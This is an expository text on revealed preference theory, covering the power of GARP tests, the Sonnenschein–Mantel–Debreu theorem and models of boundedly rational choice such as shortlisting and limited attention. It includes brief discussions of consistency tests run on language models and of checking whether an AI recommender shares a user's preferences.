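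Suppose the shopper has $10 on both days. The two budget lines now cross at 3⅓ kilos of each food. To violate GARP, she has to buy more than 3⅓ kilos of beans on Monday, when beans are expensive, and more than 3⅓ kilos of rice on Friday, when rice is expensive. She can afford at most 5 kilos of beans on Monday, so a random choice exceeds 3⅓ kilos one time in three, and the same is true of rice on Friday. The probability that both happen is 1/9, so the test's power is about 11%, and a random shopper passes about 89% of the time.

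More budgets make the test harder to pass by luck. With 25 budgets there are 300 pairs of choices. If a random chooser had a one-in-nine chance of a conflict in each pair, they would produce about 33 conflicts on average.

A high pass rate is therefore impressive only if the test is demanding. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a simple way to take both into account, which Timothy Beatty and Ian Crawford adapted to revealed preference:

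predictive success = pass rate − share of possible data that would pass.

On Bronars's benchmark, the share of possible data that would pass equals the probability that a random chooser passes. Suppose 90 out of 100 shoppers satisfy GARP on our two $10 budgets. Predictive success is 0.90 − 0.89 = 0.01, so utility maximization has done barely better than chance. Now suppose the same shoppers face many more budgets, on which a random chooser would pass only 5% of the time, and 60 of them pass. The pass rate is lower, but predictive success rises to 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. The measure runs from −1, when a theory allows almost all possible data but nobody's choices fit it, to 1, when it rules out almost all possible data and everybody's choices fit it.

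Selten derived the subtraction from a set of axioms, and other axioms would lead to other formulas. The random benchmark is also questionable, because people who don't maximize utility presumably don't choose completely at random either. A test that detects random choosers may miss people who follow habits. Crawford and De Rock describe an alternative by Andreoni and colleagues, who draw the simulated choices from those that people actually made.

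Andreoni and colleagues also have a measure that needs no model of irrational behavior. For a person who passes, they calculate how much we would have to enlarge her budgets to produce a violation. The consistent shopper from the earlier example spent $8 on Friday, when Monday's bundle would have cost $14. We would have to multiply her budgets by 1.75 before her choices formed a cycle, so her purchases satisfied GARP without testing it much.

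In *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand*, Beatty and Crawford (2010) applied Selten's measure to a large, nationally representative panel of Spanish consumers. They concluded that accounting for how demanding the test is can radically change our view of how well economic theory performs.

### Consistency in an experiment

Experimenters can avoid weak tests by choosing the budgets themselves. For *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) recruited 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each subject divided points between two accounts in 25 problems. A computer drew the budget lines at random, so a point in one account could cost more or less than a point in the other. At the end, the computer picked one problem and one of the two accounts, each equally likely, and the subject received €0.25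 for every point in that account.

Choi and colleagues used Afriat's index to score each person's consistency, and the scores varied a great deal. People with more income or education were more consistent, as were younger people. Among those mainly responsible for their household's finances, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, after adjusting for current income, education, occupation and family structure.

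The researchers interpret the score as a measure of decision-making ability that also affects how people manage money outside the laboratory. The experiment gave everyone the same information and the same odds, so ignorance of prices or bad luck can't explain a low score. The estimated link with wealth hardly changed when they added further controls for other possible explanations, such as differences in preferences or beliefs. This makes their interpretation more plausible, but it doesn't establish the direction of cause, because managing more wealth may give people practice at problems like these.

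A high consistency score also does not necessarily reveal what someone wants. Choi and colleagues note that a person who finds the problem too complex may fall back on a simple rule. Her choices can then be perfectly consistent, but the preferences inferred from them reflect the rule and may not be her own.

### Tests on language models

Researchers have also run these tests on large language models. In a 2023 study that Andrews reviews, Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 allocate budgets in problems about risk, time, food and sharing with others. Its average Afriat index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than that of people in comparable experiments, although the problems involved only two goods and fairly few budgets. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) tested four models and found that GPT and DeepSeek were more consistent than people, while Llama and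 Qwen may be within the human range. All four scored significantly higher than 100 simulated random choosers who made 25 decisions each. But Andrews also cites Wen's 2025 finding that models satisfy GARP substantially less often when the prompt assigns them a role, such as economist or biotechnology expert. A pass therefore doesn't show that a model has a stable utility function, because its choices can be consistent in a different way when the questions are worded differently. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes coherence about economic content from invariance to economically irrelevant features, and calls for checks that a model's preferences are stable before people delegate financial decisions to it. Andrews stresses that stable preferences may still be bad ones.

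### Consistent and wrong

We can calculate all of these indices without knowing anything about what a person wants. They measure how much her choices conflict with one another, not how well those choices serve her aims.

A subject in the Dutch experiment who puts every point into the first account in all 25 problems satisfies GARP and gets a perfect score, because her choices maximize the number of points in that account. But the two accounts are equally likely to pay, so whenever she could have had more points in the second account, she gave up the same chance of a larger prize. If she only wants more money, she is repeatedly making the same mistake, and no index of consistency will detect it.

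The size of a violation is just as poor a guide to how much someone has lost. Our inconsistent shopper has an Afriat index of 0.8, which means that if his ranking was fixed, he wasted at least 20% of his money on at least one of the two days. If his tastes changed between Monday and Friday, he may have bought exactly what he wanted on both days and wasted nothing. But if he only wanted as many kilos of food as possible, he paid $10 each day for 6 kilos when he could have bought 6 kilos of the cheaper food for $6, so he wasted 40% of his money, twice that minimum.

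## What is left of individual preferences in aggregate demand?

Economists often see only totals, such as how much rice a whole country buys at each price. In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that even if every buyer is rational, the total can vary with prices in almost any way, so it need not resemble the purchases of one rational person.

### Excess demand

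They studied exchange economies, in which nobody produces anything. Each person starts with an endowment of goods, sells some of it at market prices and buys other goods with the proceeds. Her excess demand for a good is the amount she wants to consume minus the amount she has, so it is negative for goods she sells. Aggregate excess demand at prices p, written Z(p), is the sum of everyone's excess demands and has one number for each good. The prices are equilibrium prices if Z(p) = 0, which means that buyers want exactly as much of every good as sellers offer.

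Suppose a farmer has 6 kilos of rice and no beans, and his utility is the kilos of rice he eats times the kilos of beans he eats. He will spend half his income on each food. If rice costs $2 a kilo and beans cost $1, his rice is worth $12, so he keeps 3 kilos of rice and buys 6 kilos of beans. His excess demand is −3 for rice and +6 for beans.

At these prices his excess demand is worth −3 × $2 + 6 × $1 = 0. The same is true of anyone who spends exactly what she earns, and therefore of the whole economy. This is Walras's law, p·Z(p) = 0. If both prices doubled, the farmer would earn twice as much and pay twice as much, so he would make the same trades. Excess demand is therefore homogeneous of degree zero in prices, meaning that only relative prices matter. Under standard assumptions it is also continuous, so it doesn't jump when prices change slightly.

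### The theorem

Sonnenschein asked whether individual rationality implies anything about aggregate excess demand beyond continuity, homogeneity of degree zero and Walras's law. The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem shows that it does not, as long as relative prices stay above some positive minimum. Suppose there are n goods and a function Z has these three properties at such prices. Then, for any number of consumers from n upward, there is an exchange economy of utility maximizers whose aggregate excess demand is exactly Z at all these prices.

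The three economists proved different parts of this. In *Market Excess Demand Functions* (1972), Sonnenschein showed that any polynomial can be the excess demand for one good over some region of prices. He also showed that at any single set of prices, excess demands and their rates of change can take any values that Walras's law allows. In 1974, Mantel proved the result for all goods at once, using twice as many consumers as goods. In *Excess demand functions* (1974), Debreu proved it with only as many consumers as goods.

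The theorem leaves out prices near zero because excess demand is not arbitrary there. If people always want more rice, they will demand enormous amounts of it when it is almost free.

### A construction with two goods

We can see how the theorem works by fixing the price of beans at $1 and letting the price of rice, q, vary between $0.50 and $3.50. Walras's law then gives the excess demand for beans once we know it for rice. Suppose we want the excess demand for rice to be

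Z(q) = −(q − 1)(q − 2)(q − 3).

The farmer sells 3 kilos of rice at every price, because he always keeps half. So we need a second consumer who buys 3 + Z(q) kilos. We give her 13 kilos of beans and no rice.

| Price of rice | $0.50 | $1 | $1.50 | $2 | $2.50 | $3 | $3.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilos she buys | 4.875 | 3 | 2.625 | 3 | 3.375 | 3 | 1.125 |
| Kilos he sells | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
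| Excess demand | 1.875 | 0 | −0.375 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 | −1.875 |

She buys more rice at $2.50 than at $1.50, which is unusual but not irrational. A higher price makes her poorer, and a poorer person may eat more of a staple food. Her choices also can't form a cycle. She can still afford her old bundle, with money left over, when the price of rice falls, but not when it rises. She therefore only reveals a preference for bundles she bought at lower prices over bundles she bought at higher ones. By Reny's result, some increasing utility function fits all her choices.

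This argument works for any amounts of rice she buys, as long as she always buys some and has enough beans to trade for it. A person who always sells rice can also sell any amounts and still be consistent. Since any curve is the difference between two positive curves, one buyer and one seller are enough to produce it.

Chiappori and Ekeland, in *Individual Excess Demands*, give a short proof for smooth functions and any number of goods. They choose each consumer's tastes almost freely, which fixes the direction of her trade at each set of prices, and then scale the trade up or down. With n goods, reaching every total that Walras's law allows takes n consumers trading in suitably different directions. With two goods, the only directions are buying rice and selling it.

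Our economy has three equilibrium prices, $1, $2 and $3. Suppose the price rises when people want more rice than others offer, and falls when they want less. From just above $2 it will climb to $3, and from just below $2 it will fall to $1, so the equilibrium at $2 is unstable. With three or more goods, prices may never settle. According to *Three Lectures on the Walrasian Hypotheses for Exchange Economies* (Brown, 1997), the theorem ended the search for reasonable conditions guaranteeing that prices always reach an equilibrium, although some economists kept trying.

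Multiple equilibria also make prices harder to explain. *Four Aspects of the Mathematical Theory of Economic Equilibrium* (Debreu 1975) notes that the model would completely explain the observed state of an economy if it had exactly one equilibrium. Economists found this too demanding and settled for local uniqueness, which means that each equilibrium is some distance from all the others. With smooth demand, this holds for almost all endowments. It holds in our example too, but even if we knew both people's tastes and endowments, we couldn't predict which of the three prices we would see.

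### The same totals from different people

If we mistook the two consumers for one person, that person would violate GARP. He would sell 0.375 kilos of rice at $1.50 and buy the same amount at $2.50, when he could have bought at the low price and sold at the high one. So aggregate data can violate GARP even when every consumer is rational.

Different people can also produce the same totals. Suppose the farmer cares more about beans, and his utility is r × b². He now keeps 2 kilos of rice and sells 4 at every price. If the other consumer buys 4 + Z(q) kilos, aggregate excess demand is the same as before at every price, and so are the total amounts of rice and beans in the economy. But when the price of rice rises from $1 to $3, she now pays 8 more kilos of beans for her rice, compared with 6 more in the original economy. So we can't work out from the totals how much the price rise hurts her.

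The preferences are underdetermined because we recorded only the sum of the trades, even though nobody in either economy makes a mistake. Pooling many people's ratings without noting who gave them loses information in the same way. A record of each person's purchases would distinguish the two economies.

### Restrictions from the distribution of incomes

Some economists took a bleak view of the theorem. Kenneth Arrow wrote that "in the aggregate, the hypothesis of rational behavior has in general no implications". One way to restore implications is to make assumptions about how people differ.

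Assuming that consumers are similar is not enough to make their total demand behave like that of one rational consumer. Brown describes a theorem by Eisenberg in which it does, provided that each person's purchases all double when her income doubles and that each person receives a fixed share of total income. If we drop either assumption, excess demand can again be arbitrary. Alan Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch proved in 1986 that dropping the first has this effect even if everyone has identical preferences and a fixed share of every good, as long as the shares are unequal.

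Werner Hildenbrand instead made an assumption about the whole distribution of incomes. He wanted to derive the law of demand, which for a single good means that people buy less in total when its price rises. An individual can violate this law, as our rice buyer does. When the price of rice rises by a cent, someone who buys x kilos becomes, in effect, x cents poorer. She also has a reason to switch to other foods, which never makes her buy more rice. But the loss of purchasing power changes her rice purchases in proportion to −x·dx/dy, where dx/dy is the extra rice she would buy with an extra dollar of income. This change is positive if she buys less rice as she gets richer.

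Suppose that many people have the same tastes and that their incomes are spread evenly from zero to Y. Since x·dx/dy is the slope of x²/2, its average over them is x(Y)²/2Y, where x(Y) is the amount the richest person buys. This average can't be negative, so the income effect can't raise total demand, even if it raises some people's purchases. Hildenbrand's result applies to all goods at once and to any distribution in which higher incomes are never more common than lower ones. Actual incomes tend to cluster some way above the bottom, so this assumption is strong, but later work derived the law of demand from other kinds of diversity.

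Chiappori, Ekeland and colleagues (2002), in *Testable implications of general equilibrium theory*, explain why this doesn't contradict the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem. For any aggregate demand, however strange, we can choose individual preferences that produce it, but we can't then also assume that those preferences are uncorrelated across people.

The law of demand also holds incomes fixed, but in an exchange economy a rise in a good's price makes its sellers richer and its buyers poorer. To conclude that there is only one equilibrium, we need a further assumption, such as that each person's share of the total supply is the same for every good.

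### Restrictions from individual incomes

Another response is to collect better data. The theorem concerns excess demand at all prices, and we normally observe a market only in equilibrium, where excess demand is zero. But we can observe how equilibrium prices change when people's endowments or incomes change. Brown and Matzkin (1996), in *Testable Restrictions on the Equilibrium Manifold*, showed that rational choice does restrict this relationship. Their test uses market prices, individual incomes and the total amount of each good, but not what each person consumed.

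Suppose Ann and Ben are the only people in a market, and we have these data:

| | Price of rice | Price of beans | Total rice | Total beans | Ann's income | Ben's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 3 kg | 6 kg | $10 | $5 |
| Friday | $2 | $1 | 6 kg | 3 kg | $10 | $5 |

Ann can't have bought more than 3 kilos of rice on Monday, so she spent at least $7 on beans and got at least 3.5 kilos of them. By the same reasoning, she bought at least 3.5 kilos of rice on Friday. As we saw earlier, with these prices and $10 budgets, anyone who buys more than 3⅓ kilos of the expensive food on both days violates GARP. So if Ann's tastes are stable and she spends all her income, the data contradict the model, however she and Ben divided the food.

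The contradiction disappears if we don't know their incomes. Perhaps Ann had $14 on Monday and $1 on Friday, and Ben had the reverse. She could have bought 2 kilos of rice and 6 of beans on Monday, and just 1 kilo of beans on Friday. If Ben bought the rest, neither violated GARP.

Brown and Matzkin write down the Afriat inequalities for each person and require that people spend their incomes and that their purchases add up to the total. They then use an algebraic method to eliminate the variables we can't observe. The same method lets us tell whether ax² + bx + c = 0 has a real solution without finding it, by checking whether b² − 4ac is at least zero. Brown and Matzkin derive a complete test for two observations. With more observations, applying it to every pair can miss some contradictions, and the general method may take impractically long. Carvajal (2005), in *Testable restrictions of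 general equilibrium in production economies*, found that the model remains testable when the economy also produces goods, even if nobody observes how much it produces.

Some parts of the theory still can't be tested this way. Brown and Chris Shannon studied economies in which each person's share of total income doesn't depend on prices. They showed that any finite data set that fits the model also fits a version in which every observed equilibrium is locally unique and locally stable. Individual rationality doesn't guarantee stability, but no one could tell from such data that an observed equilibrium was unstable.

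### Recovering individual preferences

Even when the model is testable, the data may not identify anyone's preferences. Chiappori, Ekeland and colleagues (1999) show this in *The identification of preferences from equilibrium prices*. If an economy has more than one consumer but fewer consumers than goods, rationality restricts how total demand varies with prices, but knowing total demand at every price still never identifies the consumers' preferences. We need those preferences to judge some policies, such as a gift of goods, which also changes prices and can even leave the recipient worse off.

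Chiappori and colleagues show that we can usually recover everyone's preferences if we know how equilibrium prices respond to each individual's endowment. Suppose we transfer a dollar's worth of rice from Ann to Ben. The total amount of rice stays the same, so prices can change only because Ann and Ben would spend the dollar differently. Transferring a dollar's worth of beans instead must therefore have the same effect on prices, which gives us a test of the model. Across many such changes, the price movements also reveal how each person would spend an extra dollar.

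The next step is to get from these responses to the amounts people buy. Write xⱼ for the amount of good j that a person buys, aⱼ for the extra amount she would buy with another dollar, pⱼ for its price, and y for her income. For a utility maximizer, the effect of one good's price on her demand for another is the same in both directions, once we compensate her for lost purchasing power. Differentiating this condition with respect to income gives

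∂aₖ/∂pⱼ − ∂aⱼ/∂pₖ = xₖ·∂aⱼ/∂y − xⱼ·∂aₖ/∂y.

We already know every term except xⱼ and xₖ. Differentiating again gives a second equation, and we can usually solve the two equations for both amounts. Repeating this for other goods gives her whole demand function, and from that we can recover her preferences.

This argument works only if there are at least three goods and purchases don't rise in a straight line with income. Chiappori and colleagues give an example with two goods in which recovery fails. One person's utility is ln(r − ε) + ln(b + ε) and the other's is ln(r + ε) + ln(b − ε), where r is the amount of rice, b is the amount of the other good, and ε is a small number. The first person wants a little more rice and the second a little less, and the differences cancel exactly. Total demand is the same for every small ε, whatever the prices and incomes, so we can't recover ε from it.

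The restrictions disappear if we observe only the total endowment of each good. Chiappori and colleagues prove that, for small changes around a given point, any smooth enough relationship between total endowments and prices can come from rational consumers who each own an equal share of everything, provided there are at least as many consumers as goods.

The individual data we need may be hard to get from a large economy, where one person's endowment barely affects prices. Chiappori and colleagues suggest studying small groups, such as a village where researchers can record each family's crops along with local prices. The method could also work in a large economy if people fall into a few classes with similar preferences and endowments.

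## What can choices reveal about a boundedly rational person?

Even a complete record of a person's choices can be hard to interpret if she is not fully rational. She may have a stable ranking of her options but overlook half of them, or follow a rule of thumb instead of comparing them all.

Experiments have found many choices that no single ranking can produce. *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2005) cites an experiment with three alternatives in which 64% of subjects made a cycle of pairwise choices at least once. It also cites a study of gray jays, which preferred one raisin 28 cm down a tube to two raisins at 42 cm, and two at 42 cm to three at 56 cm. None of the jays preferred the one raisin at 28 cm to the three at 56 cm.

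In the early 2000s economists began to study such choices by writing down a procedure other than maximization and looking for axioms that hold exactly when a person's choices could have come from it, as GARP does for utility maximization. They then ask which preferences her choices reveal if she does follow the procedure.

We can try several procedures on the same four choices. A person picks a from {a, b}, b from {b, c}, c from {a, c} and a from {a, b, c}. We assume she makes the same choices every time.

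### Several rankings

Perhaps she has more than one ranking and uses different ones on different occasions. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) count a person's choices as explained if each one is the best available option under at least one of her rankings. The diner who switches to steak tartare when frog legs are on the menu needs two rankings, and so does our person. The ranking a, b, c explains three of her choices, and the ranking c, b, a explains her choice of c from {a, c}.

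With N options, N − 1 rankings are always enough. To see why, suppose b is any option she doesn't pick from the full menu. For each of the other N − 1 options, take a ranking that puts that option first and b second. When she picks something other than b, the ranking headed by her choice explains it. When she picks b, at least one option must be missing from the menu, and b is the best available option in the ranking headed by a missing option.

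This kind of explanation can therefore fit any pattern of choices, and it is interesting only when a few rankings are enough. Kalai and colleagues prove that as N grows, the share of possible choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 rankings shrinks to zero, so choices that fit two rankings are unusual when there are many options.

However, the number of rankings is a poor guide to how simple her behavior is. A guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake follows a very simple rule, but explaining his choices among N slices takes log₂N rankings, rounded up, which is three for 8 slices and ten for 1,000. Explaining the choices of a voter who always picks the median of N candidates on a left–right scale takes more than N − 6√N. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that these long lists of rankings don't resemble any intuitive explanation of the guest's or the voter's choices. The smallest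 number of rankings that explains a person's choices can also be hard to find. Demuynck (2010), in *The computational complexity of boundedly rational choice behavior*, shows that deciding whether K rankings are enough is NP-complete when K is two or more, so no known method is fast on every dataset.

Even when two rankings are enough, they may not help us choose for her. The two in our example are exact opposites, and we can't tell from her choices which one reflects what is good for her.

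### Shortlisting

Manzini and Mariotti study a person who applies two criteria in a fixed order, the first to eliminate options and the second to choose from those left. A cautious investor, for example, might rule out the riskiest portfolios and then pick the remaining one with the highest expected return. A criterion may leave some pairs of options uncompared, and it need not be transitive, but it can't rank each of two options above the other.

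Our four choices come from one of their examples, in which a commuter chooses among routes to work. Suppose traffic causes delays of 14 minutes on route a, 10 on b and 18 on c, and she ignores differences of less than 5 minutes. Route c is the shortest and b is the longest. She picks b from {b, c} because its delay is 8 minutes less. In the other two pairs the delays differ by only 4 minutes, so she takes the shorter route, which is a from {a, b} and c from {a, c}. When all three are open, she rules out c because b has a much smaller delay, then takes a because it is shorter than b.

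If she is shortlisting, part of this account follows from her choices. She picks c from {a, c}, so a doesn't eliminate c in the first stage. Nor does c eliminate a, since she picks a from all three. Both therefore reach the second stage when she chooses from {a, c}, and that stage must rank c above a. When all three are available, c must be eliminated in the first stage, or it would beat a in the second. Since a doesn't eliminate c, b must.

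We can't tell from the choices which stage ranks a above b. In the account given earlier it is the second, but Manzini and Mariotti point out that it could be the first.

They prove that choices fit shortlisting exactly when they satisfy two axioms:

- **Expansion:** an option that she picks from each of two menus is also her pick when the menus are combined.
- **WARP\*:** if she picks x over y when they are the only two options, and also picks x from a larger menu containing both, then she doesn't pick y from any menu in between.

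Both conditions hold in our example. Among menus with at least two options, a is the only option she picks more than once, from {a, b} and from {a, b, c}. Combining those menus gives {a, b, c}, where she picks a, so Expansion holds. No menu lies strictly between {a, b} and {a, b, c}, so WARP* holds too. If she had picked b from both {a, b} and {b, c} but a from {a, b, c}, she would have violated Expansion, and we could reject shortlisting.

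Even if we know that she shortlists, we don't know which stage expresses what she wants. If the second stage does, she prefers c to a. But *Bounded rationality and limited data sets* (de Clippel and Rozen, 2021) discusses a diner who first eliminates dishes using an incomplete preference and then orders the cheapest one left. If c is the cheapest dish and b the most expensive, a diner who prefers b to c and has no other preferences makes our four choices, and she picks c over a only because it costs less.

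### Limited attention

A shopper may have a stable ranking but not notice every option. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, assume that she picks the best of the options she notices, which they call her consideration set. If we assume nothing about what she notices, her choices reveal nothing about her ranking, because she may overlook everything except the option she picks. So they add the condition that removing an option she hasn't noticed doesn't change which options she notices. Someone who reads only the first page of search results or considers only the three cheapest suppliers satisfies this condition.

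If removing an option she didn't pick changes what she picks, she must have noticed that option, and so she prefers her original choice to it. In our example, removing b from {a, b, c} changes her choice from a to c, so she noticed b and prefers a to b. Removing c doesn't change her choice, so we learn nothing about c from that removal.

Option c can go anywhere in her ranking. She may like c best but overlook it whenever b is on the menu. Or she may like it least, and pick it from {a, c} only because she overlooks a there. Option c can also rank between a and b.

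Masatlioglu and colleagues show that choices fit this model exactly when the preferences inferred this way contain no cycle. They also state the test as a weakened version of the weak axiom. Every set S must contain an option x* that she picks from any menu containing x* where her pick is in S and removing x* would change her pick. In our example, a can serve as x* in every set that contains it, and b can do so in {b, c}.

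With only three options, no pattern of choices can fail the test of limited attention. A person can choose from the three pairs and the full menu in 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 ways. Utility maximization allows 6 of these patterns, shortlisting allows 12 and limited attention allows all 24. Limited attention therefore scores zero on Selten's measure of predictive success, even though everyone's choices fit it. *Limited attention and models of choice* (Carpentiere and Petralia, 2025) shows that many other models of choice are special cases of limited attention that add conditions on what people notice.

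A fourth option, d, makes a contradiction possible. Suppose she picks a from {a, b, c} but c when b is removed, and picks b from {a, b, d} but d when a is removed. Then she noticed b and preferred a to it on the first menu, but noticed a and preferred b to it on the second, which no single ranking allows.

When we can infer preferences from the model, they may not be the obvious ones. Suppose someone picks x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} and x from {x, z}, but picks z from all three. Removing either x or y from the three changes her choice, so the model implies that she likes z best, although she never picks it from a pair. Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest that z may be hard to find, and that she searches for it only when she faces the difficult choice between x and y.

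They also describe a supermarket, which we can illustrate with breakfast cereals. A shopper likes granola best, then muesli, then oats, then bran, but she visits only the first aisle. That aisle holds two products. The store puts bran and oats there whenever it has them, and adds granola only if there is room left after the others. Muesli and bran can't share an aisle because both come in big boxes. When everything is in stock, she buys oats. If bran sells out, muesli takes its place and she buys muesli. If oats then sell out too, she buys granola.

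We can infer from her changes of mind that she prefers oats to bran and muesli to oats, and therefore muesli to bran. But she never buys muesli when the store has bran, so the unambiguous choice relation P* from *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) ranks bran above muesli. Our inference is correct, but only because we knew that her attention worked the way the model assumes.

If someone's choices satisfy the weak axiom, and so seem rational, the model doesn't let us infer any of her preferences, because removing an option she didn't pick never changes her choice. She may be choosing the best of all the options, or she may notice only the one she picks. Ordinary revealed preference theory avoids this problem by assuming that she notices every option.

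### Opposite preferences from the same choices

Small changes in what we assume about attention can reverse the preferences we infer. Suppose long menus overwhelm our person, so that if she notices an option on a long menu, she still notices it when other options are removed. De Clippel and Rozen call this model choice overload and show how to infer preferences from it. She picked a from {a, b, c}, so she noticed it there and must also notice it in {a, c}. Since she picked c from {a, c}, she prefers c to a.

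Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, make nearly the opposite assumption about an AI system that recommends options but may misread the menu. For example, when asked for the most interesting paper on political polarization from the economics literature, it might recommend one from a political science journal. They assume only that if the AI counts an option as part of one menu, it also counts that option as part of every larger menu containing the first. Suppose our four choices were the AI's recommendations. It recommended c from {a, c}, so it must have counted c as part of that menu, and therefore also as part of {a, b, c}. It recommended a from {a, b, c}, so it ranks a above c. By the same argument, it ranks a above b.

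| Assumed procedure | a and b | b and c | a and c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting | a above b, in an unknown stage | b above c, in the first stage | c above a, in the second stage |
| Limited attention | a above b | either | either |
| Choice overload | either | either | c above a |
| Misread menus | a above b | either | a above c |

All four procedures fit the choices perfectly. If we have to choose between a and c for this person, our answer depends on which procedure we think she follows. The relation P* doesn't rank a and c, so we can't use it to choose between them.

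One more observation can sometimes rule out a procedure. Under the misreading model, an AI that ranks a above c but recommends c from {a, c} can't have counted a as part of that menu. It therefore can't count a as part of the menu {a} either, so it would have to recommend something else when offered only a. If it recommends a, the model is wrong.

Kops and Tsakas ask whether a user can check that an AI shares her preferences. A single axiom is enough to test their model, but the AI's recommendations generally reveal only part of its ranking, so they may all suit her even though its ranking differs from hers. Kops and Tsakas can recover the whole ranking if they also assume that whenever the AI treats one menu as part of another, the first really is part of the second. But this assumption concerns how the AI reads menus, which the user can't observe.

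### Costly information

Overlooking an option can be sensible if looking takes effort. Buyers of second-hand cars, for instance, pay most attention to the leftmost digit of the odometer, according to research cited in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets*. Masatlioglu and colleagues point out that someone who weighs the effort of inspecting each option against the likely benefit will satisfy their condition on attention, as long as the menu doesn't give her new information. So their test can't distinguish deliberately overlooking an option from doing so by accident.

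In 2015 the economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean published a test of whether people allocate their attention optimally, a hypothesis known as rational inattention. The experimenter must know the true state of the world and record how often a subject takes each action in each state. Suppose a screen shows 100 red and blue dots, and it is equally likely that 51 are red or that 51 are blue. The subject bets on the majority color and wins a prize if she is right.

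Caplin and Dean's first condition is that she makes good use of whatever she has noticed. If she bets on red 40% of the time when red is the majority and 60% of the time when blue is the majority, then blue is the more likely color whenever she bets on red. She could do better by switching those bets to blue, so her choices violate the condition.

The other condition concerns how she divides her attention between problems. Suppose she is right 80% of the time when the prize is $2 but only 60% of the time when it is $10. Her expected winnings from one problem of each kind are 0.8 × $2 + 0.6 × $10 = $7.60. If she had swapped her attention between the two problems, she could have expected 0.6 × $2 + 0.8 × $10 = $9.20 for the same total effort. If she only cares about expected money and effort, no cost of attention can explain her choices. Caplin and Dean proved that choices fit optimal attention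 at some cost exactly when they satisfy the first condition and no reshuffling of attention between problems would raise total expected utility.

If she is instead right 60% of the time for $2 and 80% of the time for $10, her choices pass the test, and we can put limits on what the extra attention costs her. Being right 20 percentage points more often is worth 0.2 × $2 = $0.40 in the smaller problem and 0.2 × $10 = $2 in the larger one. She gave the extra attention only in the larger problem, so its cost is between $0.40 and $2.

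This is useful for partially identifying her cost of attention, but not what she wants. We had to assume she prefers winning the bet to losing it, because we couldn't tell her mistakes from her successes without knowing which color she was trying to match.

### Menus we haven't observed

The axioms for shortlisting and limited attention assume that we know what a person would pick from every menu. With 10 options, there are 1,013 menus of two or more, far too many for most experiments. One response is to check whether a model's conditions hold on the observed menus, as Manzini and Mariotti did in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (2007). De Clippel and Rozen show that this test is too lenient, because choices can pass it even when no way of filling in the missing choices fits the model.

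Suppose we see only the three pairwise choices from our example. A standard axiom of rational choice requires that whatever a person picks from a menu, she also picks from any smaller menu that contains it. None of the pairs contains another, so these choices alone cannot violate the axiom. But she rejects each option in one of the pairs, so any choice from all three would violate it.

The problem can be harder to spot in other models. De Clippel and Rozen give six choices that appear to fit limited attention. If we name their options after fruit, the choices are:

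| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| apple, elderberry | elderberry |
| elderberry, fig | fig |
| apple, banana, date | date |
| apple, date, elderberry | apple |
| banana, date, elderberry | banana |
| banana, elderberry, fig | elderberry |

When we remove the date from the fourth menu, she switches from the apple to the elderberry. So she had noticed the date, and she prefers apples to dates. When we remove the banana from the last menu, she switches from the elderberry to the fig, so she prefers elderberries to bananas.

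The model makes contradictory predictions about what she would pick from just a banana and a date, so it is wrong even though nobody has offered her this pair. When there was also an apple, she picked the date although she prefers apples, so she must have overlooked the apple. Removing it can't change her choice, so she would pick the date from the pair. But when there was also an elderberry, she picked the banana although she prefers elderberries, so by the same reasoning she would pick the banana.

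A researcher who checked only the six observed menus would miss the contradiction. The ranking apple, date, elderberry, banana, fig explains all six choices if the chooser notices only the fruit she picks and the fruits she likes less, and this pattern of attention satisfies the model's rule on those menus.

De Clippel and Rozen derive correct tests for both models but prove that each is NP-hard to apply in general. An experimenter can avoid this difficulty by choosing the menus well. For limited attention, it is enough to add a menu of the shared options whenever choices from two menus violate the weak axiom. In the fruit example, that means adding three pairs: apple and date, banana and date, and banana and elderberry. For shortlisting, it is enough to offer every pair and every set of three whose pairwise choices form a cycle, and our four choices meet this condition.

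### Telling the procedures apart

Observing more choices can help us tell some procedures apart. Suppose a shopper picks laptop x over laptop y, but switches to y when the shop adds a third laptop that is slightly worse than y. She never picks this decoy over either of the others. She therefore picks x from each of its pairs but not from all three, which violates Expansion and rules out shortlisting. Her choices fit limited attention if she notices y only when the decoy is next to it. But even if we assume limited attention, we can infer only that she prefers y to the decoy, which we could have guessed, and not how she ranks x and y. The decoy may also have worked by giving her a reason to choose y rather than by drawing her attention to it.

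To learn more, we usually need evidence about how she chose. Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest eye-tracking, brain imaging and records of what people look at online. In our four-choice example, if we know that she considered a before picking c from {a, c}, limited attention implies that she prefers c to a. If we know that she considered c before picking a from all three, it implies that she prefers a to c. If she did both, limited attention is wrong, but shortlisting still fits her choices. But eye-tracking shows only where she looked, and she may look at something without considering it.

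A stronger assumption can replace such evidence. Masatlioglu and colleagues note that if a person always considers at least two options, her choices from pairs reveal her whole ranking. But in our example those choices form a cycle, so under this assumption we would reject the model.

Caplin and Dean have also studied what people would choose if they had to stop searching early. Suppose our person would take a from {a, c} if we stopped her early, but switches to c when she has more time. If we assume she always keeps the best option she has found so far, we can infer that she has seen both and prefers c. If she chooses c from the start, we can't tell whether she ever saw a.

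Response times might also help. If a second stage takes extra time, a shortlister should be slower with {a, c}, which needs both stages, than with {b, c}, which needs only one. Her speed with {a, b} would then suggest which stage puts a above b. But people may also be slow because two options are almost equally good, so the experimenter would have to rule that out.

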